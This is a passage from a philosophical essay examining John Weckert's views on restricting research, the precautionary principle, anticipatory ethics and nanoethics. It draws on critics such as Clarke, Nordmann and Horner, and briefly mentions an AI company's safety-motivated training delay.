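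O'Mathúna (2011), in *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology*, favours a standard between these. He adopts the European Commission's test of "reasonable grounds for concern", which requires some preliminary scientific evidence and not just speculation about what might go wrong. His main example is carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon. Industry made about 500 tons of them in 2008. A review published in 2009 found no data on human exposure, but most of the 21 animal and tissue studies it covered showed significant damage. The tubes also resemble asbestos in shape, and animal studies suggested that they could cause mesothelioma, a rare cancer associated with asbestos.

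That seems enough for a prima facie case. Yet O’Mathúna supports protective equipment for workers, controls on their exposure and many more toxicity studies, rather than a halt to research. This is the better response, because finding out how dangerous the tubes were took more research. But his test suits harms that give some warning, as the nanotubes did in animals. A machine that copies itself out of control might cause a disaster before there was good evidence of the danger.

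Weckert's rule also gives researchers a reason not to look for danger. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article, Alessandra Arcuri points out that if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its makers may deliberately avoid gathering information about it. Under Weckert's rule, the people best placed to discover a danger are often the researchers whose work the discovery would stop. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents would have to offer some evidence of serious harm and developers would have to supply certain information before anyone approved their work.

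### Responsible researchers or the state?

Someone also has to decide whether a critic has made a prima facie case. Weckert cites the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who thought that some research could justifiably be off limits but that nobody can forbid it in the way God forbade Adam and Eve to eat the fruit. The philosopher Marcello Pera considered four candidates for making such decisions. He rejected the state as a threat to freedom, committees of experts because nobody is an expert in ethics, and scientists because they would serve their own interests. That left the people as a whole. Weckert objects that the people could decide only through endless referendums or through the state, which Pera had already rejected. He thinks the realistic candidates are the state and the scientists.

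He prefers the scientists. States can easily abuse control over science, and have done so, and he would give them a role only in "extreme circumstances", which he does not define. But scientists who decide for themselves what to study must also answer for the results. Weckert holds a person accountable for an event on three conditions:

- The person caused the event, or knowingly allowed it when they could have prevented it.
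- They intended to cause or allow it, or they allowed it through neglect or carelessness.
- They were free to choose.

Carelessness probably matters most in research, since few researchers mean any harm. Weckert explains it through the legal duty of care, which the British judge Lord Atkin stated in 1932. People must take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee are likely to injure their neighbours. A "neighbour" is anyone so closely and directly affected that they should have that person in mind. Weckert argues that professionals, including scientists, claim a special trust from society and take on this duty in return. On this view, a researcher who avoided looking for an obvious danger would be negligent, which partly answers Arcuri's worry.

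The duty applies more clearly to the maker of a device than to the discoverer of the principle behind it. A company that makes pacemakers knows whom a fault would injure, but a mathematician whose theorem is used in a surveillance system twenty years later could hardly have had its victims in mind, and other people chose to build the system. Weckert holds scientists responsible when their knowledge almost inevitably leads to harm, but he says much less about knowledge that leads to harm only sometimes. Baltimore's doubts about prediction also give researchers an excuse, because it seems unfair to blame them for harm that nobody could have foreseen.

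Weckert also does not really answer Pera's complaint about self-interest. He says self-regulation could work, and looks to better education and the kind of open ethical discussion that already existed in genetics but not in computing. These might make researchers more conscientious. But a conscientious researcher can still misjudge a project their career depends on, so it would be better if somebody else decided whether the critics had a case.

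A recent decision in AI research resembles Weckert's rule, although neither he nor Anthropic, the AI company that made it, draws the comparison. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. As in Weckert's rule, the developers postpone work for the sake of safety, and they restrain themselves, as he preferred. But Anthropic decides for itself when the model is safe enough to train. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether there was any way to know that the pause was real. Amodei's *We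 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) rejects a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Weckert's reply to Baltimore, that restrictions at least make a discovery less likely, does not address the worry about who makes it.

### The precautionary principle

Weckert returned to the subject in a 2006 article with James Moor on nanotechnology and the precautionary principle. The principle is a family of rules that call for action against a possible serious harm before it is scientifically certain. Clarke (2009) sets out and criticises their argument in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*.

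The principle has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a weak version, says only that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Clarke thinks this is compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A strong version, from a 1994 conference on the seas, says that if the worst case is serious enough, even a small doubt about safety is enough to stop an activity. The Wingspread Statement of 1998 comes closest to Weckert's rule of 2001, because it puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity that threatens health or the environment. Clarke points out that this statement is weak if proponents have to show only that the likely benefits exceed the costs, and strong if they have to show that there is no risk of serious harm. Weckert's demand for a "good case" for safety can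 likewise be weak or strong, depending on what proponents have to show.

Critics say that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid both an action and the precaution against it. Suppose a new drug might have deadly side effects. Under the principle, the government must hold it back for more tests. But patients whom the drug would have saved may die during the delay, so the principle also forbids holding it back.

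Weckert and Moor try to resolve this problem by ranking duties. Negative duties not to harm others are generally stronger than positive duties to do good. It is wrong to let a child drown when one could easily save her, but it is worse to drown her. They place a third kind between these two, the duty to prevent harm that one's own past conduct may cause. Someone who took down a sign warning of deep water has a stronger duty to save the child than a passer-by has. On this ranking, the government in the drug case could choose to withhold the drug, because releasing a drug that kills people breaks a negative duty, while withholding one that would have cured them breaks only a positive duty.

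Clarke objects that this doesn't help when both choices involve the same kind of duty. He takes an example from Neil Manson about the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The United States had an intermediate duty to comply, because its emissions contribute to climate change. But complying might cause economic hardship and massive unrest, and the government is partly responsible for the social conditions that make unrest likely. So it also had an intermediate duty not to comply.

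The objection is sound, but the example exaggerates the problem. Two duties of the same kind can differ in strength, and the evidence that emissions do damage is far better than the evidence that the protocol would have led to massive unrest. O'Mathúna's test would probably exclude the unrest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a solution by Daniel Steel, who requires that a version of the principle never recommend against its own precautions. If it does, its users must demand better evidence of harm until the contradiction disappears. However, both solutions give up the idea that the slightest doubt is enough, and they rely on evidence where Weckert and Moor relied on duties.

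Clarke also denies that negative duties always outweigh positive ones. He imagines that a well-meaning civilian is about to set off a bomb by accident, and that Clarke can stop him only by knocking him out with a rock. It seems right to throw the rock and save many lives. The example is imperfect because the bomb would presumably kill the civilian too, so knocking him out may be in his own interest. In a better example, a firefighter running to a burning school may rightly push a stranger out of the way, even if the stranger breaks a wrist.

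So weighing duties takes judgement, as Clarke says, and Weckert and Moor have not found a simple test. Their distinction is still useful because it gives a reason for caution when the likely harms and benefits are about equal. Weighing costs and benefits takes judgement too, most obviously when it means putting a money value on human life.

Their answer also depends on who makes the choice. A company that chooses not to develop a drug fails to help patients, but a government that bans the drug prevents others from helping them, which is more like holding back a swimmer on her way to the drowning child. The government cannot as easily say that its caution breaks only a positive duty. If so, the distinction between positive and negative duties supports restraint by researchers better than prohibition by the state, which fits the preference Weckert expressed in 2001.

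## Can ethics usefully judge technologies that do not yet exist?

Under Weckert's rule for research, people should act on a danger before it has done any damage. Computer ethicists had seldom tried to do this. Most of them worked as James Moor described in his 1985 essay "What is Computer Ethics?", which Weckert calls the most influential paper in the field. Moor argued that computers matter so much because people can program them to do any task that consists of inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. People therefore keep finding uses for which they have no adequate rules. Moor called this lack of rules a policy vacuum, and computer ethicists saw their job as helping to fill it.

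One of Weckert's examples is copying software. It is a bit like copying a book and a bit like taking a television set, except that the owner still has the program afterwards. The old rules conflict when applied to software, so people have to work out a new one.

Nanotechnology soon produced vacuums of its own. Adam Keiper describes one in *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* (The New Atlantis, 2007). Samsung sold a washing machine that released silver ions to kill bacteria, and environmentalists feared that the silver would build up in the environment and kill microbes there. The US Environmental Protection Agency said it could regulate the machine as a pesticide because Samsung advertised that it killed germs. Samsung could have avoided the rule by changing its advertisements, without changing the machine.

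Weckert calls this approach reactive, or "ethics-last", which he means as a description, not a criticism. Its advantage is that people can judge a technology, such as the washing machine, by effects they already know. But once a technology is established, it may already have done a lot of unnecessary harm, and changing it is expensive. David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. People don't know what a technology will do while it is still easy to change, and by the time they find out, changing it is hard.

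### Ethics in step with the technology

The proactive, or "ethics-first", approach has the opposite weakness, because it depends on predictions. Weckert uses two remarks to illustrate how wrong predictions can be. Thomas Watson of IBM supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for perhaps five computers, and Bill Gates supposedly said in 1981 that 640 kilobytes of memory ought to be enough for anybody. Gates has denied saying this, and there is no good evidence that Watson made his remark. The remarks are also odd evidence against bold speculation, since both are underestimates.

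Weckert thinks people have to predict anyway, and do so every day. His answer comes from a 2004 article in which he and Moor argued that ethics-first and ethics-last are "poor solutions to a false dichotomy". Moral judgements about a technology depend partly on facts, and the facts change as the technology develops. Ethicists should therefore keep reassessing it, considering both what it has done and what it will probably do next.

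Weckert finds a precedent in Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In a 1960 essay, Wiener wrote that people's understanding of their machines should keep pace with the machines' performance. He believed that machines could produce things their makers had not put into them, so makers who waited to see what happened might find out too late. He did not conclude that they should stop building them.

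In 1969 Joseph Weizenbaum foresaw a new division in society between people who could benefit from computers and people who lacked the training to use them. Weckert considers this more sophisticated than the first discussions of the "digital divide" many years later, which were about access to computers. Yet Weizenbaum was wrong about speech recognition. His first forecast may have succeeded because it applied a familiar inequality, in education, to existing machines, while the second was about what researchers would never manage to do.

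Moor and Weckert's advice is sensible, but it doesn't remove Collingridge's dilemma. An ethicist who reviews a technology every year still has to decide each time whether to ask for changes on weak evidence or wait for better evidence while the changes become harder to make. Regular review mainly helps people correct their mistakes, which is a reason to begin with measures that are easy to undo.

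### Designing with values in mind

Weckert would also like ethicists to help decide what a technology will be, rather than only predict its effects so that people can prepare for them. He cites Batya Friedman and colleagues on "value-sensitive design", Helen Nissenbaum on embodying values in systems, and Philip Brey on "disclosive" computer ethics, which reveals the moral choices hidden in a design. They all want engineers to build systems that support the values people care about.

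The keyword lock on the experimental speech implant is a small example of how design can make ethics less dependent on accurate prediction. The researchers did not need to forecast how often users would reveal private thoughts. They knew it could happen and gave users a way to prevent it. Design also raises the question of whose values engineers should build in, since an employer who orders a monitoring system may value exactly what the staff object to. Weckert says designers should ask what kind of society and what kind of lives we want, but he does not say who should decide when people want different things.

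He also expects the ethics of computing and of medicine to merge as the technologies do, because bioethicists had been discussing human enhancement for some time. A brain implant makes this plausible. A surgeon needs the patient's informed consent to implant it, a standard matter of medical ethics. Two years later, the manufacturer may change the software so that the implant collects different data, which the patient never agreed to. An ethicist who knew only about operations, or only about software, could easily overlook this problem.

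### Is nanoethics a separate field?

When Springer launched *NanoEthics* in 2007 with Weckert as editor-in-chief, he was open about his doubts about the field. Springer's announcement, *Nanoethics* (2007), quotes him as saying that the journal's subject included the uncertainties about nanoethics itself. Keiper reports that he wrote in his first editorial that it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense". According to Chemistry World, the contributors to the first issue broadly agreed that bioethics and computer ethics had already addressed many of the issues, including privacy, safety and machine intelligence.

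The philosopher Armin Grunwald had reached a similar view two years earlier. In *Nanotechnology* (Grunwald 2005), which cites Weckert's Lilliputian essay, he searched systematically for ethical questions that nanotechnology raised for the first time and found hardly any. Mostly he found familiar questions becoming more or less important. He saw something new in the large role visions of the future played in public debate, and in how previously separate lines of ethical thought were coming together. But he thought the proposal for an independent nanoethics was exaggerated.

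In *Nanoethics*, a later chapter for a companion to the philosophy of technology, Weckert grants that most of the issues, and perhaps all, are not new. He says this may not matter, because old problems can arise in new or more urgent ways. He had defended computer ethics in much the same way. People speak of environmental ethics and media ethics because each deals with a cluster of problems that became important enough to need a name, whereas nobody speaks of "telescope ethics" when someone spies through a telescope.

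The reply is a good reason to study the problems, but a weaker one for treating them as a single field. The problems of computer ethics all involve one very adaptable kind of machine, whereas nanotechnologies include sunscreens, computer chips and ways of delivering drugs, which have little in common except the scale at which people make them. Someone studying silver in waste water will not learn much from someone studying brain implants. It therefore seems that Grunwald was right that there was no need for a new discipline, and that Weckert was right that there was work to do. They hardly disagree, since Grunwald noticed separate lines of thought meeting, which is what Weckert meant by the merging of ethics.

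Weckert also cites Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, who argued in the journal's first issue that there is an ethics of new and emerging technology in general, though there may be no nanoethics. They found that people argue about one new technology much as they argued about the last. Promoters promise benefits, and critics first dispute the benefits and then appeal to rights, fairness or the good life. These appeals are hard to settle, so the debate tends to drift back to measurable risks, which experts can manage. One of their examples comes from Philip Bond, a US under-secretary of commerce, who said in 2004 that it would be unethical to halt nanotechnology when it might feed the hungry and enable the blind to see, an argument people could make for any sufficiently promising technology.

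This finding could embarrass ethicists, because people who make the same arguments about every technology may not be responding to the technology at all. The charge of "playing God" is open to that suspicion. Weckert's argument about links between brains avoids it, because it relies on the fact that people control their thoughts less well than their actions, which would be no objection to a telephone. Knowing the patterns can also improve a debate. Participants who know that such discussions drift towards measurable risks can notice when everyone has stopped asking whether the product is worth having.

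### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, made a more damaging objection in the same issue, in a paper on which Weckert had given him comments. *If and Then* (Nordmann 2007) describes a habit of starting with a barely possible technology and ending with a consequence that demands attention now. If people could ever conquer ageing, they would indeed have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. But Nordmann thinks some enthusiasts drop the condition and treat anyone who doubts the research as an accomplice to murder, although nobody knows whether the research can succeed.

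Nordmann has three complaints about ethical speculation on future technologies. He thinks it relies on credulity and wastes scarce ethical concern on implausible futures. He also thinks people cannot really imagine being something other than they are, so they instead picture a machine that runs faster or lives longer. Weckert comes close to this third point when he admits that he has no idea what having an eagle's eyesight would be like, but he takes this ignorance as a reason to keep asking whether enhancements would make life better.

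One of Nordmann's examples of credulity is a forecast in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants. According to the minutes, paralysed patients could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, about five letters, four years later. At a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at about the speed of natural speech by 2020. But "a similar rate" can mean two things. If the speed kept multiplying by twenty every four years, it would overtake ordinary speech in about 2013. If it kept rising by 9.5 bits each year, it would reach only 173 bits, or some 22 letters, a minute by 2020. The date in the minutes fits neither calculation and was little more than a guess, but the workshop was right about the direction of progress. In 2023 teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco reported implants that let paralysed people communicate at 62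 and 78 words a minute, about half the speed of conversation.

Nordmann contrasts such forecasts with the debate on global warming, in which people first confirmed that the trend was real and then asked what to do about it. He wants ethicists to ask why anyone should accept a promised technology now, and what the promise shows about present problems.

Weckert and three co-editors argued in a 2007 book on nanoethics that advanced nanotechnology may be unlikely, but would be so disruptive that people should think about it anyway. They thought it was better to raise an irrelevant concern than to be unprepared. Nordmann and Rip (2009), who quote this argument in *Mind the gap revisited*, answer that it leaves out what else ethicists could have done with the time. Many were discussing devices that read thoughts, while few were discussing deep-brain stimulation, which already helped patients with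 Parkinson's disease and could also alter moods and even personalities.

The editors are right that a small chance of a very large harm deserves some attention, but they don't say how much, and anyone can imagine a more disruptive scenario. The supply of ethical concern is not entirely fixed, however. Keiper notes that the US Congress required researchers to spend part of the federal nanotechnology budget on societal and ethical questions, and named the enhancement of human intelligence as one of them. Without the grand visions, some of that money might never have gone to ethics. Nordmann and Rip would probably see this as part of the problem, because they think ethicists who discuss the visions make them more credible.

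Another defence is that speculation has uses besides forecasting. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that it can bring out neglected values, suggest new ways to frame an issue and let people raise questions they might not otherwise ask. Nordmann accepts something like this. He does not object to imagining enhanced people to understand ourselves better, as long as nobody presents the exercise as foresight.

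### Testing the charge on a tapped brain

Nordmann himself supplies a good test in a footnote about Moor and Weckert's 2004 article. They wrote that, in theory, nanotechnology and wireless transmission could let someone tap a person's brain without their knowledge. Reading thoughts might be difficult, but picking up signs of a mental state such as anger or sexual arousal "might be rather easy". Nordmann calls this highly qualified, and he is right, since the claim remains conditional throughout.

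Weckert was less careful in 2007. He used "may" and "might" through most of his discussion of enhancement, but concluded that computer ethicists would find it difficult to avoid questions about an enhanced good life. Nordmann's charge seems fair there, because the conclusion drops the "if" that the discussion depended on.

Twenty-two years later, the 2004 forecast looks fairly good. Californian legislators have been dealing with tools that infer workers' emotional states and with data taken from their nervous systems, much as Moor and Weckert's distinction would suggest. Decoding words a person says silently still requires surgery and a cooperative patient. Moor and Weckert were less accurate about the means, since employers can estimate mood or tiredness with visible devices rather than secret nanotechnology.

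It is much harder to show that the forecast helped anyone. The lawmakers took up the subject once such devices existed, which is how the reactive approach works. A correct warning may still have helped by giving later ethicists a distinction they could use, but that benefit is modest and hard to trace.

Nordmann's charge also fits some of Weckert's other cases better than others. It is strongest against the highly enhanced neighbours with whom Weckert might be unable to talk. It is weak against the remote-controlled rat, because scientists had already built one and because Nordmann himself wants ethicists to study deep-brain stimulation, which he says brings to mind remote-controlled humans. He also wants them to study the cheap radio tags and "smart environments" that were spreading at the time, and Weckert had been doing something close to this when he wrote about sensors and privacy.

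### How much foresight is enough?

David Horner rejected prediction more thoroughly than Nordmann did. In *Nanoethics*, a conference abstract responding to an early version of Moor and Weckert's paper, he argues, as Baltimore did about research, that people cannot know enough about the future to base decisions on it. His reasons are that people never have complete information, that a prediction can change the events it is about (which he calls an Oedipus effect), and that technologies often do the opposite of what their makers intended.

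The Oedipus effect, in which a prediction influences the event it predicts, is less of a problem for ethics than for other kinds of forecasting. An ethicist who warns that a sensor will destroy privacy hopes that people will heed the warning and prevent it from coming true. But the effect makes such warnings hard to assess afterwards, because a false alarm and a successful warning can look the same.

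Horner also reports his critics' arguments. They point out that programmers could foresee the "Y2K" bug, the fault in software that could not handle dates after 1999, because they knew how the existing software worked. They add that not knowing everything is different from knowing nothing, and that complete scepticism would leave people unable to prepare for anything. Weckert similarly says that some prediction about nanotechnology is both necessary and possible. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, agrees that uncertainty is a major problem for this kind of ethics, but thinks only methodologically sound forecasting and futures studies can overcome it.

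How much forecasting an ethicist needs depends on the question. Horner borrows a distinction between whether something could happen, whether it should and whether it will. Weckert can argue that a brain link that exposes its user's thoughts should not be built, even if he doesn't know whether anyone ever will build one. But a government deciding whether to spend money on brain links or on silver in waste water also needs some idea of what will happen, so it should probably ask engineers as well as philosophers.
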